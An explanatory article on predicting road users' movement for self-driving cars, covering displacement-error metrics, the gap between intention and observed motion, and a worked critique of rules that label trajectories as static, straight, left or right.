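# Predicting Whether Road Users Will Stop, Go Straight, Turn Left or Turn Right

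## Why a self-driving car has to predict other road users

In a self-driving car, software steers, brakes and accelerates instead of a human driver. The car shares the road with pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers, and to choose its path it must estimate where each of them will be over the next few seconds. A component called the predictor makes this estimate. Researchers call its task trajectory prediction, motion prediction or motion forecasting, and mostly use the three names interchangeably. One way to do the task is to classify each road user's movement, for example as standing still, going straight, turning left or turning right, and then work out a likely path from that class.

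### From the sensors to the brakes

Suppose a cyclist is riding towards a junction ahead of a self-driving car. The car has cameras and, in many designs, also radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Detection software finds the cyclist in each new batch of sensor data and outputs a box with the object's type, size and position. Tracking software links that box to the cyclist's earlier boxes to form a record of the cyclist's movement. Engineers call these two steps perception.

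The predictor forecasts where the cyclist will go, using the cyclist's history and often a map of the lanes and the histories of other nearby road users. It passes the forecast to the planner, the software that chooses the self-driving car's path and speed. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes how the planner excludes paths that could end in a collision and selects a safe one from the rest. A controller then converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and braking. The whole process repeats many times a second.

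Mistakes in one stage of the software affect the stages after it. *Deep Learning-based Vehicle Behaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Applications* (Mozaffari, Al-Jarrah and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of detection software that labels an ambulance as an ordinary car, so the predictor cannot allow for the ambulance's effect on the traffic around it. Another problem is that researchers usually train predictors on clean histories, but the histories in a moving car are noisy and have gaps.

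Some developers now combine perception, prediction and planning. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the connections between separate modules brittle, since a predictor can produce forecasts that the planner cannot use well. They survey systems that learn all three steps together, with the driving plan as the final objective. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tsla, Wayve and Waabi are developing networks that go from raw sensor data directly to steering commands. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar, though it has an interest in defending its own hybrid design. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a sensor module that still outputs individual objects, and a slide by Tsui (2026), in *ML at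 Waymo*, shows a single decoder producing both the car's driving actions and forecasts for other road users, so a system can merge the steps and still make explicit forecasts.

### Why the present position is not enough

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and its brakes take hold half a second after an event on the road. The car covers 5 m in that time. It then brakes at 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 100 / 8 = 12.5 m. The car therefore needs 17.5 m and three seconds to stop.

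Suppose the front of the car is 20 m from the point where its path crosses a pedestrian's. The pedestrian is 2.8 m from the strip of road that the car will pass over and is approaching it at 1.4 m/s, an ordinary walking pace, so both will get there in two seconds. Software that checked only for people in the car's way would detect no one until the collision. If the software forecasts the crossing and responds at once, the car stops 2.5 m short of the pedestrian's path. If it responds half a second later, the car travels 5 m before the response and another 5 m before the brakes take effect. That leaves 10 m for braking, and the car reaches the pedestrian's path at about 4.5 m/s (16 km/h).

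Braking harder, at 8 m/s², would stop the car in a little over 11 m. But braking distance grows with the square of speed, and at 20 m/s the gentler stop takes 60 m and 5.5 seconds.

A self-driving car needs a predictor to identify the few people near its path who will enter the road. On a busy street, someone is nearly always within 2.8 m of that path, close enough to step out, but most of these people will stay on the pavement. A car that braked for all of them would hardly move and would be a hazard to the traffic behind it.

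Prediction cannot help with a road user the sensors have not yet detected. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov says "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers a metre in every tenth of a second of delay.

### A trajectory as data

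The software represents the cyclist's movement as a trajectory, which is a list of positions, seen from above, at equally spaced times, written as (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on. The predictor receives the observed part of the trajectory and forecasts what follows, over a length of time called the prediction horizon. Some systems add speed and heading to each position, but the coordinates are enough to define the task.

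Much of the research on pedestrians uses two sets of recordings, ETH and UCY, filmed on university campuses and in pedestrian areas. The predictor receives 8 positions 0.4 s apart, which researchers count as 3.2 s, and has to forecast the next 12, or 4.8 s. Each position has two coordinates, so the input is 16 numbers and the output is 24. For vehicles the intervals are usually shorter. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) gives its predictors one second of history at ten positions a second and has them forecast the next six seconds.

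The stopping times above show why horizons of this length are useful. A two-second forecast would not cover even the three seconds a car needs to stop from 10 m/s.

### One past, several futures

A car approaches a junction in a lane whose arrows allow both going straight and turning left. Abdel Madjid and colleagues point out that the software has to treat both as possible until the driver signals or begins to steer. Mozaffari and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a car slows at a junction without changing its heading and may be about to turn either way. More computing power will not resolve these cases, because what the software has observed so far is the same whichever way the car goes next.

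A single forecast gives one path per road user, which is simple for the planner to use, but that path may be one that no road user takes. If half the cars with a certain history turn left and half turn right, the single path with the smallest average squared error runs straight ahead, between the two. Yin, Lu and Mou (2025) warn in *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* that where several routes are open, the average of the possible paths may be physically impossible to follow.

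A multimodal prediction gives several separate paths for a road user, each with a probability or confidence score, so the planner can act on the likely one while allowing for another. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) says that six paths per road user is now usual.

### Measuring the error

To score a forecast, researchers wait until the true path is known and measure how far the predicted path is from it. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and true positions over the whole horizon. The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between the last predicted position and the last true one. The example below shows two forecasts made before a cyclist slows down and turns left. Positions are in metres, and the second coordinate increases to the cyclist's left.

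| Time | True position | Forecast A, straight | Error of A | Forecast B, left | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 0 | (4, 0) | 0 |
| 2 s | (8, 1) | (8, 0) | 1 | (8, 1) | 0 |
| 3 s | (9, 4) | (12, 0) | 5 | (9, 5) | 1 |

Forecast A has an ADE of (0 + 1 + 5) / 3 = 2 m and an FDE of 5 m. Forecast B has an ADE of 0.33 m and an FDE of 1 m.

Predictors that output K possible paths are commonly scored on only the smallest error among them, which gives the measures minADE and minFDE. For pedestrians, K is often 20. A predictor that produced both forecasts in the table would score 0.33 m, even if it had assigned a probability of 90% to going straight and the planner had acted on that.

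When a predictor makes several guesses and is scored only on the best one, nobody can pick out that guess without knowing the true path, and a car has to act before then. Extra guesses can also lower the error without any better understanding of how people move. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues showed this in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (2019), using a predictor that assumes each pedestrian will keep the same speed and direction. Its average displacement error (ADE), averaged over the five ETH and UCY scenes, was 0.39 m. They then turned the predicted direction by random angles, typically up to about 25 degrees either way, drew 20 such paths and scored only the best. The error fell to 0.28 m, compared with 0.32 m under the same scoring for Social GAN, a neural network built to generate varied paths. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent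 Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) notes that the bias increases with the number of guesses.

For more recent models, Yin and colleagues compared the lowest error in 20 trials with the average over all 20. On one ETH scene, using the average raised SingularTrajectory's average displacement error (ADE) from 0.35 m to 1.47 m and its final displacement error (FDE) from 0.42 m to 2.78 m. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) also reports averages, because the minimum gives credit for occasional "lucky" samples.

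But averages favour predictors that commit to one path, because a predictor that rightly allows for a left turn scores worse every time the road user goes straight. Some better scores take the stated probabilities into account, but Knoche and colleagues found that the popular benchmarks reward different behaviour. Scoring the closest endpoint rewards a predictor for bunching its paths around the most likely outcome, while the main score on Waymo's public benchmark, which uses the confidence attached to each path, rewards spreading them out. They propose training the predictor to get the probabilities right, then selecting a handful of paths to suit a given benchmark.

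It is also unclear how much small differences in these errors matter on the road. Bouzidi and colleagues connected several predictors to planners and ran them through 50 simulated scenes with other traffic the car had to deal with. A version of one predictor cut down by 86% had a slightly larger minADE than the full version (0.64 m against 0.60 m). Yet with a planner that prepares for several forecasts at once, the smaller version collided in only one scene (2%) and the full version in four (8%), though these are too few collisions to conclude that the smaller one is safer. With the same planner, crude predictors that used only a vehicle's current motion got a clearly lower overall driving score than any of the learned ones. Accuracy seems to matter up to a point, after which a difference of a few centimetres in ADE is a poor guide to how well the car will drive.

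### Four classes of movement

At a crossroads, a pedestrian is standing at the kerb looking at a phone, a cyclist is riding straight across, an oncoming car is turning left and a van is turning right into a side street. In *INTENT*, Tang and Ma (2025) build a predictor around these four classes, which they call static, straight, left and right. Left and right are relative to the road user's own direction of travel. For each road user, the predictor outputs four class probabilities that sum to 1, so a cyclist nearing the junction might get 0.02 for static, 0.68 for straight, 0.25 for left and 0.05 for right. In training, the software determines the correct class by applying a rule to the recorded path. Many other predictors output several paths without naming any classes, but the paths can still form similar groups. Schöller and colleagues noticed that Social GAN's paths seemed to fall into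 straight, left and right groups, which the pedestrians did not always follow. Tang and Ma accept that real movement often doesn't fit neatly into one class, and that one pedestrian's path may suggest both walking straight ahead and turning left.

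## What "intention" means when only movement is observed

Tang and Ma use the term "intention classes" for static, straight, left and right, although all four are kinds of movement. An intention is a state of mind, which no sensor can record. A driver's trip to a supermarket illustrates the difference. The driver comes to a crossroads, and the supermarket is 200 m down the street on the left.

| Term | Meaning | For this driver |
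|---|---|---|
| Goal | The place a road user is heading for | The supermarket |
| Intention | What the road user has decided to do | To turn left at this crossroads |
| Manoeuvre | A complete, recognisable unit of movement | The left turn |
| Action | Something the road user observably does | Indicating, slowing, starting to steer |
| Trajectory | Positions at equally spaced moments | A row of points that bends to the left |

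A self-driving car's sensors can detect another driver's actions and trajectory, and the manoeuvre once it has begun. The software has to infer the driver's goal and intention, and neither determines the other. A driver heading to the supermarket could turn left at this junction or go straight on and take the next left, and the driver behind may turn left at this junction to go home.

Wanting something is also different from intending it. Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu (2026), in *The human intention. A taxonomy attempt and its applications to robotics*, give the example of someone who wishes to win the lottery but has no intention of playing. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) uses Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention as "choice with commitment". Commitment makes intentions useful for prediction because a driver who has settled on a left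 turn stops considering the other roads, gets into the correct lane and slows down.

### Two definitions for road users

Tang and Ma define an intention as a subjective tendency to take a particular action or to reach a particular place. By that definition, turning left and reaching the supermarket are both intentions. Girase, Gang and colleagues (2021), in *LOKI*, distinguish the two. They define a goal as the final position a road user wants to reach within the prediction horizon, and an intent as how the road user gets there. They forecast five seconds ahead, which is too short a time to reach the supermarket, so the driver's goal would be a point just inside the side street. According to Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu, psychologists make a similar distinction between the intention to phone someone and the intention to get up and go to the phone.

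LOKI is a dataset from Honda's US research institute, presented in a paper alongside a predictor. The three earlier intention datasets that the paper compares it with label only pedestrians, but LOKI labels vehicles as well. It covers more than 28,000 road users in 644 scenes from Tokyo, which last 12.6 seconds on average. It labels each vehicle as moving, stopped, parking, changing lanes, turning left or turning right, and each pedestrian as moving, stopped, waiting to cross or crossing.

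The predictor first estimates a goal, then alternates between estimating the road user's intent and forecasting the next position. Its errors were up to 27% lower than those of earlier predictors, though much of that improvement remained without the intention labels. When it forecast a single path, adding the labels cut the average displacement error for vehicles from 2.37 m to 2.23 m. The gain was larger for lane changes (2.93 m to 2.47 m) than for turns (2.76 m to 2.69 m). For pedestrians, scored on the best of 20 paths, the labels did not help. Girase and colleagues suspect their pedestrian labels were too coarse, since those labels don't include directions such as left and right.

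Annotators recorded what each road user was doing in every frame, and the researchers then used the action 0.8 seconds later as the intention label for that frame. Two seconds before a driver starts to turn, the label would still be "moving", even if the driver had chosen the route before leaving home.

Papers often use "intention" to mean the action itself. *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (Rasouli and Kotseruba, 2024) found that papers on pedestrian "intention prediction" nearly always predict actions. For vehicles, *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) treats the intention as the manoeuvre (keeping the lane, changing left or changing right).

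### From movement to intention

The case for inferring intentions from movement depends on three premises:

1. People act on their intentions.
2. Different intentions leave different traces in people's movement.
3. The traces appear early enough for a self-driving car to use them.

If these hold, software can infer an intention from the observed part of a trajectory, then use that intention to predict the rest of the path. This works for the supermarket driver, who means to turn and, a few seconds before the corner, slows down and moves over in a way that drivers going straight on usually don't.

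But people do not always act on their intentions. The driver might be talking to a passenger and miss the turn. A predictor that gave "left" a high probability would then be right about the intention and wrong about the path. Such failures are common in harder physical tasks. In *That was not what I was aiming at!*, Surendran and Wagner (2022) recorded ten people throwing a ball at a target 1,227 times, and 47% of the throws were mistakes. Drivers surely miss their turns far less often, but the result of a movement can still be poor evidence of its purpose.

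A more frequent problem is that people cannot yet do what they intend. A pedestrian who wants to cross a busy road stands at the kerb until there is a gap. Rasouli and Kotseruba report that viewers of PIE, a set of street videos, judged that 1,285 of 1,834 pedestrians (70%) intended to cross, but only 499 of 1,781 (28%) crossed in front of the filming car. This difference overstates how many gave up, because the viewers counted an intention to cross anywhere on the street, and some people may have crossed after the car had gone.

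Pedestrians with different intentions can also produce the same trajectory while they wait. Someone waiting for a gap in traffic and someone waiting for a bus can both appear as a series of nearly identical positions. Where they are looking may help to distinguish them. Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu note that we can guess the intention of a person at a crossing who is watching the traffic light. But a predictor such as INTENT receives only positions, so it can't use this evidence.

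A trace is useful only to the extent that it is more common with one intention than with another. In an invented example, 30 of every 100 cars approaching a junction turn left. Of those 30, 90% slow down on the approach, as do 30% of the other 70. So 27 cars slow and turn left, while 21 slow and do something else, and slowing raises the probability of a left turn from 30% to 27 / 48, or 56%. If the lights have just turned red, every car slows whatever its driver intends, so the probability stays at 30%, but software that ignored the lights would still estimate 56%.

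Movements can also suggest the wrong intention. *Learning Pedestrian Actions to Ensure Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a person at a bus stop who steps into the road to see whether the bus is coming. From an approaching car, this can look like the start of a crossing. Tang and Ma give the example of a pedestrian who walks around a parked car to continue straight ahead. A predictor that relied on the last few steps would forecast a turn. They rightly argue that knowing the intention would correct this forecast, but their model receives no information about parked cars and has to infer the intention from the same steps.

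The traces may appear too late to be useful. The car in the earlier braking example needed three seconds to stop from 10 m/s, so it could not stop gently if the only sign of a turn came one second before the turn. Detecting the sign also takes time. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) includes a recorded scene in which a vehicle began a lane change to the left before the method's estimate of that intention had risen. A stronger intention to move right then replaced the intention to move left, probably because another vehicle had suddenly cut in.

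Changes of mind like this one limit the value of early warning, since an intention inferred four seconds ahead has more time to change than one inferred a second ahead. Some intentions last longer than others. *PSI* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a study of pedestrians in front of cars, separates a general plan to cross the road from the intention to step out now. The plan usually lasts for the whole encounter, but the intention to step out can change with each passing car, so a predictor has to keep revising its estimate. If it receives only positions, it can detect a change of mind only after the person moves differently.

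### What a label computed from a path records

To train INTENT, Tang and Ma compute each label from the complete trajectory, including the part the predictor has to forecast. The label therefore describes what the person did, whether or not they intended it. The driver who missed the turn gets "straight" if the label rule works as it should, and the pedestrian who never found a gap gets "static".

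Hung, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Discontent with Intent Estimation In-the-Wild*, call this the "intention by outcome" problem. They worry about systems that would count an intention as real only if it was carried out, and they study people who intended to speak but did not as a counterexample. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), which draws on law and philosophy, also holds that a definition of intent should not depend on success. When a person commits to an act, the result is still in the future, so whether they intended it cannot depend on what happens later.

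By that standard, a predictor that matches 90% of computed labels has forecast behaviour correctly 90% of the time, but how often it was right about intentions is unknown.

One alternative is to ask people to watch the video and judge what the road user intends, as was done for PIE and PSI. But their answers are also guesses, and people readily see intentions. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by the psychologist Fritz Heider in which participants watched a film of moving geometric shapes and attributed intentions, emotions and personalities to them.

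### Whether a planner needs intentions at all

A planner has to keep the car clear of other people, so it needs predictions of where they will be, and what they intend seems irrelevant. For example, a planner given the true intention of the driver who missed the turn would have prepared for the wrong path. *Learning Pedestrian Actions to Ensure Safe Autonomous Driving* similarly predicts whether a pedestrian will cross in front of the car, and avoids calling this intent because camera images alone do not supply enough context to infer intent.

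A pedestrian's intention can matter even when it doesn't change the forecast. Suppose two people are standing at the kerb as a self-driving car approaches, one waiting for a gap in traffic and the other for a bus. If neither will move in the next two seconds, the correct two-second forecast is the same for both. But if the car slows for an unrelated reason, the person waiting to cross may take this as an invitation and step out a second later. The car's planner therefore has reason to treat the two people differently before either has moved.

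People can also keep an intention after failing to carry it out. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* reports Heider's view that people who fail to achieve what they intended will try another way. A driver who meant to take the supermarket turning but has just passed it may brake hard, make a U-turn or take the next left, while a driver who never meant to turn is unlikely to do any of these.

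The planner needs one forecast of what the pedestrian will do if the car slows, and another for if it doesn't. Both are forecasts of behaviour, so a predictor that made them reliably would seem not to need a separate concept of intention. But a recording contains only one of these futures. If the car kept its speed and the pedestrian stayed put, the computed label is "static" whether or not the pedestrian would have crossed in front of a slower car.

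Some predictors therefore estimate both. *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes a model with one output for whether a pedestrian will cross and another for the present action, so it can label a person both "will cross" and "waiting". Rasouli and Kotseruba trained an existing model to estimate the viewers' judgement of intention and to predict the crossing. It got both right in 63% of samples, only the crossing right in 23% and only the intention right in 11%. They conclude that the two estimates can complement each other, but they did not test whether a car would drive better with both.

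### Intentions that fit no fixed class

*Investigating Contextual Variations in Explaining Plausible Narratives of Social Intention in Driving* (Oh, 2026) objects to using fixed classes at all. When a driver hesitates at a junction, a defensive driver nearby may see caution, while an aggressive one may see incompetence. Oh considers both readings valid and argues that software discards this ambiguity when it picks a single class.

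Oh also compares two pedestrians standing at a zebra crossing, one looking at a phone and the other at the traffic. The four-class scheme would label both as static, and a predictor that extrapolated their current speed of zero would forecast that both stay where they are. A human driver would be warier of the one with the phone, who might step out without looking. Oh proposes labels such as "yielding" and "distracted", and wider safety margins when a person's behaviour can be interpreted in conflicting ways.

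The work is a bachelor's thesis that builds its scenarios from published studies, and Oh acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework on a large number of people. The proposed labels are also classes, though there are more of them. Not every difference in interpretation matters for planning. Whether the hesitating driver is cautious or incompetent matters only if it changes what that driver is likely to do next. Distraction may well change what the pedestrian with the phone does next.

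## How a recorded path is labelled static, straight, left or right

To train a predictor that outputs class probabilities, researchers need examples whose class is already known. Traffic recordings contain positions but no classes, so people or software must add the classes. Tang and Ma use software with a rule that labels a recorded path "static", "straight", "left" or "right", or leaves it unlabelled.

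The rule uses the future part of the path, but Tang and Ma apply it only to training data. In testing, INTENT has to estimate the class from the observed part alone, so the rule gives it no unfair advantage.

### INTENT's rule, step by step

A complete trajectory in the ETH and UCY recordings has 20 positions, 8 observed and 12 to forecast. The software first calculates a speed for each step, dividing the distance between two successive positions by the time between them:

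vₜ = √((xₜ₊₁ − xₜ)² + (yₜ₊₁ − yₜ)²) / Δt

It also calculates a heading, the angle between the step and the x-axis, from −180° to 180°. The heading increases when someone turns left and decreases when they turn right, except when it jumps between 180° and −180°.

People who turn left may start out in any direction, so their raw coordinates can look quite different. The software therefore shifts each path to start at (0, 0) and rotates it until the last observed position lies on the x-axis. If φ is the angle of the line from the first observed position to the last, the new coordinates are:

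x′ₜ = (xₜ − x₁) cos φ + (yₜ − y₁) sin φ

y′ₜ = (yₜ − y₁) cos φ − (xₜ − x₁) sin φ

For example, if someone walks from (2, 1) to (2, 4.5) in the observed part, φ is 90° and the last observed position becomes (3.5, 0). After the rotation, x′ is the distance forward and y′ is the distance to the left.

Finally, the software counts how many times each sequence falls from one time step to the next. For someone walking steadily forward, x′ never falls. For someone wandering back and forth, it falls often. The software then applies these tests from the top and stops at the first one the path passes:

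| Label | Mean speed | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Below 0.01 | None |
| Straight | Above 0.2 | Standard deviation of y′ below 5; x′ falls at most 5 times |
| Right | Above 0.1 | Both conditions for straight; y′ and the heading each rise at most 5 times |
| Left | Above 0.1 | Both conditions for straight; y′ and the heading each fall at most 5 times |

The standard deviation measures how widely the sideways positions spread around their average. For KITTI, a set of recordings made from a moving car, Tang and Ma replace every 5 in the table with 20. They list the limits on the spread and the counts as a single setting, although the first is a distance and the second is a number of time steps.

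A path that fails every test gets no label. Tang and Ma explain that real movement is often too irregular for the rule, so they label only the smoother paths and mask out the rest when training INTENT. In use, INTENT still has to divide its probabilities among the same four classes, even when someone hesitates at the kerb.

It is unclear which part of a trajectory determines its label. Tang and Ma say that they compute labels from the complete trajectory, but they define the speeds and headings over the observed part only. If only the observed part is used, a pedestrian who stands still for the observed 3.2 s and then steps into the road is labelled static.

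It is also unclear whether every path is rotated before it is labelled. The published settings mark the data as "transformed" for only two of the seven datasets, and they don't make clear whether this applies to the labels. If it does, someone in one of the other five datasets who walks in a straight line towards lower x values fails the test for straight and gets no label, because their x-coordinate falls at every step.

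### A left turn labelled straight

Suppose a pedestrian takes a 0.5 m step every 0.4 s. The first 8 positions run straight ahead, from (0, 0) to (3.5, 0). The pedestrian then turns 90 degrees left, and the remaining 12 positions run from (3.5, 0.5) to (3.5, 6). The observed part already lies along the x-axis, so the rotation changes nothing.

The mean speed is 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 m/s, which is too fast for static and fast enough for straight. The sideways positions are eight zeros followed by 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on up to 6. Their average is 1.95 m and their standard deviation is about 2.1 m, well below the limit of 5. The forward position increases to 3.5 m and then stays there, so it never falls. The path meets every condition for straight, so the rule labels this sharp left turn "straight".

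Changing the limit on the spread would not help, because the tests for left and right include both conditions for straight and change only the minimum speed, which is lower. Anyone moving faster than 0.2 m/s who meets those conditions has already been labelled straight, and anyone who fails them cannot be labelled left or right. The rule can label a path as a turn only if the mean speed is between 0.1 and 0.2 m/s, or at most 0.72 km/h. People normally walk faster than that, and cars rarely turn corners so slowly.

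Even if speed were measured per time step, the range for turns would still be unusually slow, at 0.25 to 0.5 m/s for the pedestrians and 1 to 2 m/s for KITTI, which has ten positions a second.

Tang and Ma therefore almost certainly used a different rule from the printed one. If they did use the printed rule, INTENT had hardly any examples of two of its four classes. The published results don't show which rule they used, because Tang and Ma measure displacement errors and running time, and a network can forecast positions well even if its class labels are poor.

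The most likely misprint is an inequality sign in the third and fourth tests. They probably ought to require a standard deviation above the limit, because a turning path should have a large sideways spread. Even with the sign corrected, the pedestrian's path would pass the test for straight before the software reached the tests for turns, because its sideways spread of 2.1 m is below 5 m. To exceed 5 m with the same turn, the pedestrian would have to run at 3 m/s.

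The limit must also have been smaller, or in a different unit, because 5 m is wider than most traffic lanes. One of the datasets, the Stanford Drone Dataset, records positions in pixels of a drone's video, and Tang and Ma list the same thresholds for it as for the pedestrian data in metres. If a pixel covers 4 cm, a limit of 5 pixels is 20 cm, a plausible allowance for someone walking in a straight line.

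With the sign corrected and a limit of 0.5 m, the rule labels the example correctly. The pedestrian's path fails the test for straight, then fails the test for right because y′ rises 12 times. It passes the test for left because y′ never falls, so the software returns "left".

Other paths would still get the wrong label or none. If the pedestrian turned 100 degrees instead of 90, x′ would fall at each of the last 12 steps, and the path would get no label. If the pedestrian turned left only for the last five steps, y′ would rise exactly five times. The test for right allows five rises and comes before the test for left, so a perfectly recorded left turn would be labelled "right". In practice, small wobbles in the earlier steps would usually push both counts above five and leave the path unlabelled.

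### Telling standing still from measurement error

INTENT's threshold for static is a speed of 0.01 m/s. That is a movement of 4 mm between positions recorded every 0.4 s, or 1 mm in KITTI, where the interval is 0.1 s. Tracking software and people marking video frames rarely locate road users that precisely.

Measurement errors make a stationary person appear to move. If the errors at each time step are independent and typically 1 cm in each direction, the average apparent step is about 1.8 cm, or 0.044 m/s in the pedestrian data, which is more than four times the threshold. The errors would have to be about 2 mm or less to bring the average below the threshold. The rule may still find static pedestrians where a recording repeats the same position exactly, but then the label depends on how someone prepared the data.

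The stationary person with 1 cm errors gets no label, since every class other than static requires a mean speed above 0.1 m/s. The same applies to anyone with a mean speed between 0.01 and 0.1 m/s. Between 0.1 and 0.2 m/s, the printed rule allows turns but not straight movement. Someone moving in a perfectly straight line at 0.15 m/s would be labelled "right", because their sideways position stays constant and so never rises.

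Harder and Behl (2025), in *Trajectory-to-Action Pipeline (TAP)*, set the threshold for a stopped vehicle by hand at 0.1 m/s, ten times INTENT's value. They note that sensor noise makes parked cars appear to move if the threshold is too low, while slow cars appear to have stopped if it is too high.

Gadzhiev and Morochko (2026), in *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency*, use distance instead of speed. They call a road user stationary if its path over the next six seconds is shorter than 1 m. Small errors can add up to a metre over 60 steps, so they also exclude anyone whose recorded positions are all less than 2 m from where they finish. This second check removed 376 road users, most of whom had stopped but had jittery recorded positions.

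### Rules based on angles

Gadzhiev and Morochko also define a turn differently, comparing a road user's heading at the start of the forecast with its direction over roughly the last 2 m of the recorded path. They count a difference below 15 degrees as straight and one above 45 degrees as a turn, and put anything in between in a separate intermediate group. The pedestrian in the example changes direction by 90 degrees, so they would label the path a turn. Their rule does not distinguish left from right, though the sign of the angle would be enough to do so.

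Angles have an advantage over sideways distances, which depend on speed. With a limit of 0.5 m on the standard deviation, the pedestrian in the example would have to turn by about 14 degrees to count as turning, and someone walking half as fast by about 29 degrees. The angle rule has the same boundaries for both, as long as they move far enough for the software to measure a direction.

The angle rule also correctly labels a path as straight when a pedestrian walks around a parked car and continues in the original direction, because the first and last headings match however wide the detour. But the label depends on when the forecast starts. A car halfway round an 80-degree corner has only 40 degrees left to turn, so it goes into the intermediate group.

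Gadzhiev and Morochko applied the rule to 24,984 recordings from Argoverse 2, a dataset of driving in six US cities:

| Group | Recordings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 18,518 | 74.1% |
| Turn | 3,213 | 12.9% |
| Intermediate | 2,415 | 9.7% |
| Stationary | 462 | 1.8% |
| Undefined | 376 | 1.5% |

They then plotted 100 random paths from each group and checked their labels with the help of an AI assistant. Three of the 500 labels were wrong, all in the turn group. In each case, the heading stored in the dataset differed from the road user's direction of movement.

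An earlier version of the rule took the final direction from the last 0.5 m of the path. It labelled some stopped vehicles as turning when their recorded positions drifted backwards. Gadzhiev and Morochko replaced it before training any predictor.

Their choice of 15 and 45 degrees is still partly arbitrary. They used the groups to compare a small neural network with simple extrapolation on straight paths and on turns, and repeated the comparison with limits of 10 and 30 degrees and of 20 and 60. Their conclusions stayed the same, but this does not show that 15 degrees is the right limit for training a predictor.

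### Labels for each moment

A single label for a whole path cannot record when a turn began. Some rules instead label each moment. Alosaimi, Alhamdan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Drive*, tried to predict drivers' next manoeuvres from their brain signals, using recordings of four people driving on public roads in Durham, England. Their rule needs two thresholds, one for speed and one for the rate at which the car's heading changes:

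- Below the speed threshold, the car is stopped.
- Above it, the car is turning left if its heading is changing to the left faster than the second threshold, and turning right if it is changing to the right faster than that.
- If its heading is changing more slowly, the car is moving straight, unless it is travelling backwards.

The intention label is the road user's action between 0.1 and 1 second later. Girase and colleagues used LOKI's hand-labelled actions in much the same way.

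Alosaimi and colleagues chose both thresholds by looking at graphs of speed and turning, placing them between clearly separate groups of measurements. They then checked some of the resulting labels against video. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar approach, with thresholds based on knowledge of driving and an initial look at the data.

Labelling each moment makes a rule more sensitive to brief errors, so many rules require a movement to last. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, a path counts as a turn only if the sideways movement and the change of heading are both large enough in at least 15% of its time steps. But it counts as straight only if both measurements stay below a limit at every time step, so one bad measurement can put a straight path in the "uncategorized" group.

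In *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025), a lane change begins when a vehicle is at least 0.2 m from the centre of its lane and keeps moving in the same direction for at least half a second. It ends when the vehicle is entirely inside the new lane and does not move back during the next second. This rule requires lane positions, which a list of the vehicle's coordinates does not include.

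### Learning the thresholds from data

Researchers choose most of these thresholds by judgement, and a value that suits one dataset may not suit another. Harder and Behl's Trajectory-to-Action Pipeline, or TAP, calculates most of its thresholds from the recordings. They designed it to find similar driving situations in large datasets so that engineers could compare how different self-driving cars handle them.

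TAP labels steering and speed separately, in four stages. The first sorts steering into left turn, right turn and straight, and speed into accelerating, decelerating and maintaining speed. The second adds a label for stopped vehicles. The third adds a label for merges, where a turn one way is followed within four seconds by a turn the other way. The last divides turns into gradual, medium and aggressive, and speeds into slow, medium and fast.

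The output is a sequence of labels. In one of Harder and Behl's examples, a car goes straight for one second, turns right until 4.6 seconds and then goes straight again. INTENT's rule would give this whole path a single label.

To choose the thresholds, TAP averages each vehicle's measurements over one-second intervals, divides the averages into groups, and calculates the average difference between pairs of values within each group. For example, if one group has turning rates of 1, 2 and 3 degrees per second and another has 10 and 14, the average differences are 1.3 and 4. TAP squares the gap between these two figures, which gives about 7.1, and adds up the squares for every pair of groups. It adjusts the thresholds in small steps to minimise this total.

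This makes the groups about equally varied. But the calculation doesn't account for junctions or what a driver would call a turn, so it could divide the numbers neatly without producing useful categories of driving.

Harder and Behl ran TAP on 25,889 vehicle trajectories from Waymo's public motion dataset, each nine seconds long. The resulting boundary between straight and turning was 0.0283 radians per second, or about 1.6 degrees per second. A car that follows a bend with a radius of 300 m at 10 m/s turns at 1.9 degrees per second, so TAP labels it as turning even if the driver is staying in lane. TAP does not use the shape of the road, so it cannot distinguish this car from one that is turning off the road.

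The thresholds also depend somewhat on the initial guess. Harder and Behl tried three initial guesses for the boundary between straight and turning, and the final values ranged from 0.0273 to 0.0320, a difference of 17%. They kept the set of thresholds with the lowest total. People still chose the stopping speed, the four-second limit for merges and the classes themselves.

Harder and Behl report that TAP is 30% more precise than average displacement error (ADE) at finding similar trajectories. They paired each trajectory with the one that had the smallest ADE from it, then checked whether both had the same TAP labels. The labels differed in 7,924 cases (31%), and they counted each as a failure of ADE.

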